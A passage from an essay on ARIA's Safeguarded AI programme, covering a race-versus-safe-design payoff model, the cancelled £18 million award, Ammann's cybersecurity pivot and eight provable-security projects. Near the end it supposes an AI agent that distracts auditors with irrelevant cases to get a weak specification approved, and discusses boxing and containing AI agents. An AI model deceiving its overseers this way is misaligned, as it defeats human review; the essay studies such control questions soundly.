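Both players also have to put the risk of disaster above a third. Suppose one puts it at 50 percent and the other at 20. The optimist expects 0.79 from defecting and defects. The pessimist, foreseeing this, expects 0.28 from choosing mainstream too and only 0.08 from not doing so, and therefore chooses mainstream. One optimist is enough to start a race that the pessimist thinks has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster.

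Players who saw no risk at all would still prefer joint safe design to a race, by 0.66 to 0.55. This preference comes from the assumption that the loser of a mainstream race keeps only a tenth of the value, not from concern about safety. If the loser kept half, two players who saw no risk would get 0.75 each by racing.

The threshold is also sensitive to some of the other assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest fixed.

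| Assumption changed | Accident risk above which joint safe design holds |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Discount rate of 1% instead of 5.33% | 9% |
| Verified agents earn nothing during the ten years | 41% |
| Safe design has a 20% accident risk instead of 0.6% | 47% |
| Safe design takes 20 years instead of ten | 54% |

A patient government might therefore accept the bargain at a risk of 10 percent, while investors who want quick returns would refuse it at a risk of 30 percent.

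In the third row, the income from verified agents hardly affects the argument, because most of the value of safe design comes after the ten years, when the players release unrestricted AI. The argument depends instead on the agents making this release safe within a decade. Pathogen monitors and software without exploitable bugs might do that, though better battery controllers would not. The model assumes that the agents succeed and that the total risk, including everything after the ten years, is then only 0.6 percent.

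### The award ARIA cancelled

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the competition for the £18 million machine-learning award shortly before applications closed. It had planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he had expected. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, had found the same trend.

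He therefore expected general models to acquire many of the skills the programme needed without a dedicated team. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably select none of the applicants. When he mentioned this to colleagues, the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

His forecast has held up well for proof-writing. General programming agents now complete many machine-checked proofs about software without special training, and they can propose certificates for small control systems. It is less clear that the forecast holds for the rest of the award, under which the organisation was also supposed to train large neural controllers that are easy to verify. Skill at writing proofs doesn't produce such a controller, and the spacecraft controllers described earlier were far smaller, with only a few coefficients.

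The decision also undid much of the original plan for secrecy. If general models learn to train verified agents and find proofs, the companies that build those models decide who can use these skills. Dalrymple now hopes that the companies will train their models with ARIA's open-source tools. He argues that a proof checker gives better feedback than a set of test cases, because a program has to be correct in every case to pass the checker.

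ARIA moved the £18 million to those tools and widened their scope from physical control systems to software, hardware and teams of AI agents. Today's proof software was designed for people, who work slowly and a few at a time. The new platform should let many agents work on one large model in parallel, each with its own copy, and reject any change that lacks a required proof. If an agent added a battery to the model of a fleet, the platform would check only what the new battery affects.

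### A second thesis, without the consensus

In 2026, Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In her thesis, published in May, Ammann accepts that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA's stated reason is that the pace of AI progress has falsified the assumption that AI companies might hold dangerous models back. The applications were meant to show these companies a much safer way to deploy such models than a chatbot open to everyone.

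In the game's terms, the players have chosen mainstream. If one player then moved to safe design alone, its payoff would fall from 0.28 to 0.08, so a successful demonstration might have changed little. Better defences don't have this problem, because a verified firewall protects its owner whatever a rival does. Dalrymple had suggested such a firewall as the first test of the new tools. It would secure connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These connections once had their own wires but now often use the internet.

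Ammann's plan also differs in using fleets of AI agents, directed by a small human team, instead of a research AI in a box. Ammann says nobody should have to trust these agents blindly, but she concedes that their usefulness depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. She lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

A proof checker is only a partial answer to that question. It will reject a false proof even from an agent nobody can steer, but the agents are also supposed to help people write specifications and to point out hidden assumptions and awkward cases. An agent that wanted to get a weak specification approved could distract the auditors with cases that don't matter. The box was also meant to limit what an agent does to its surroundings while it works, and a proof checker doesn't do that.

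ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award because AI was improving too quickly, and it turned away from physical applications because companies were releasing dangerous models and defences had become urgent. It based these decisions on judgements about timing and politics, not on a finding that the workflow fails. If anything, faster progress makes the search for proofs more feasible than Dalrymple expected in 2024.

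But the change also means that ARIA will not soon learn whether the hardest technical steps are possible. Nobody in the programme trained a large controller, proved it safe in an audited model of a grid and compared it with the grid's existing operations. Ammann describes the frontier as running from discrete to continuous systems, from certain to imprecise probabilities, and from pure software to software that depends on physics. Cybersecurity lies mostly at the easier end of each range, and success with software would be little evidence of how well anyone can model a battery. ARIA gives good reasons why cybersecurity is urgent enough to come first, and it still intends to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

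### Eight projects for provable security

The cybersecurity call, which ARIA published on 20 May 2026, had two tracks. Blue teams build security-critical components and prove their most important security properties, and a red team attacks those components. DARPA's HACMS programme had shown that such a defence can withstand attack, but it took so much human work that it was limited to small systems. ARIA wants to find out how far AI can raise that limit.

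*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from the programme, compares the effort it envisions to the work of fixing the Y2K bug. Projects run in eight-week sprints, and the teams reconsider how much to attempt after each one, because a target that is out of reach in one sprint may be feasible with the models available a few months later.

The case for urgency has since become stronger. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language (*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, The Straits Times, 24 October 2026). Fixing such flaws one at a time leaves others to be found, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of them if the specification covers that class.

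ARIA has since announced eight projects that share £22 million. They are meant to produce proofs for software and hardware of the quality used in industry, with targets ranging from the code on millions of Android devices to the containment of AI agents. ARIA has announced no results so far. The containment work could also matter for the original plan, since a verified barrier around today's agents would be a first version of the box that a research AI needs.

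These projects will face a harder test than most verified systems have. Each team has to state its assumptions and the attacks it claims to resist, and ARIA will have a central partner attack every finished system. The attackers can look for the kinds of gaps that earlier verified systems had. If an attack succeeds, the teams will learn whether the proof, the specification or the model of the attacker was at fault.

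ARIA is still looking for teams. Its *Funding opportunities* lists about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each blue team. Innovate UK Business Connect gives 31 October 2026 as a cut-off for proposals, with further reviews every quarter.
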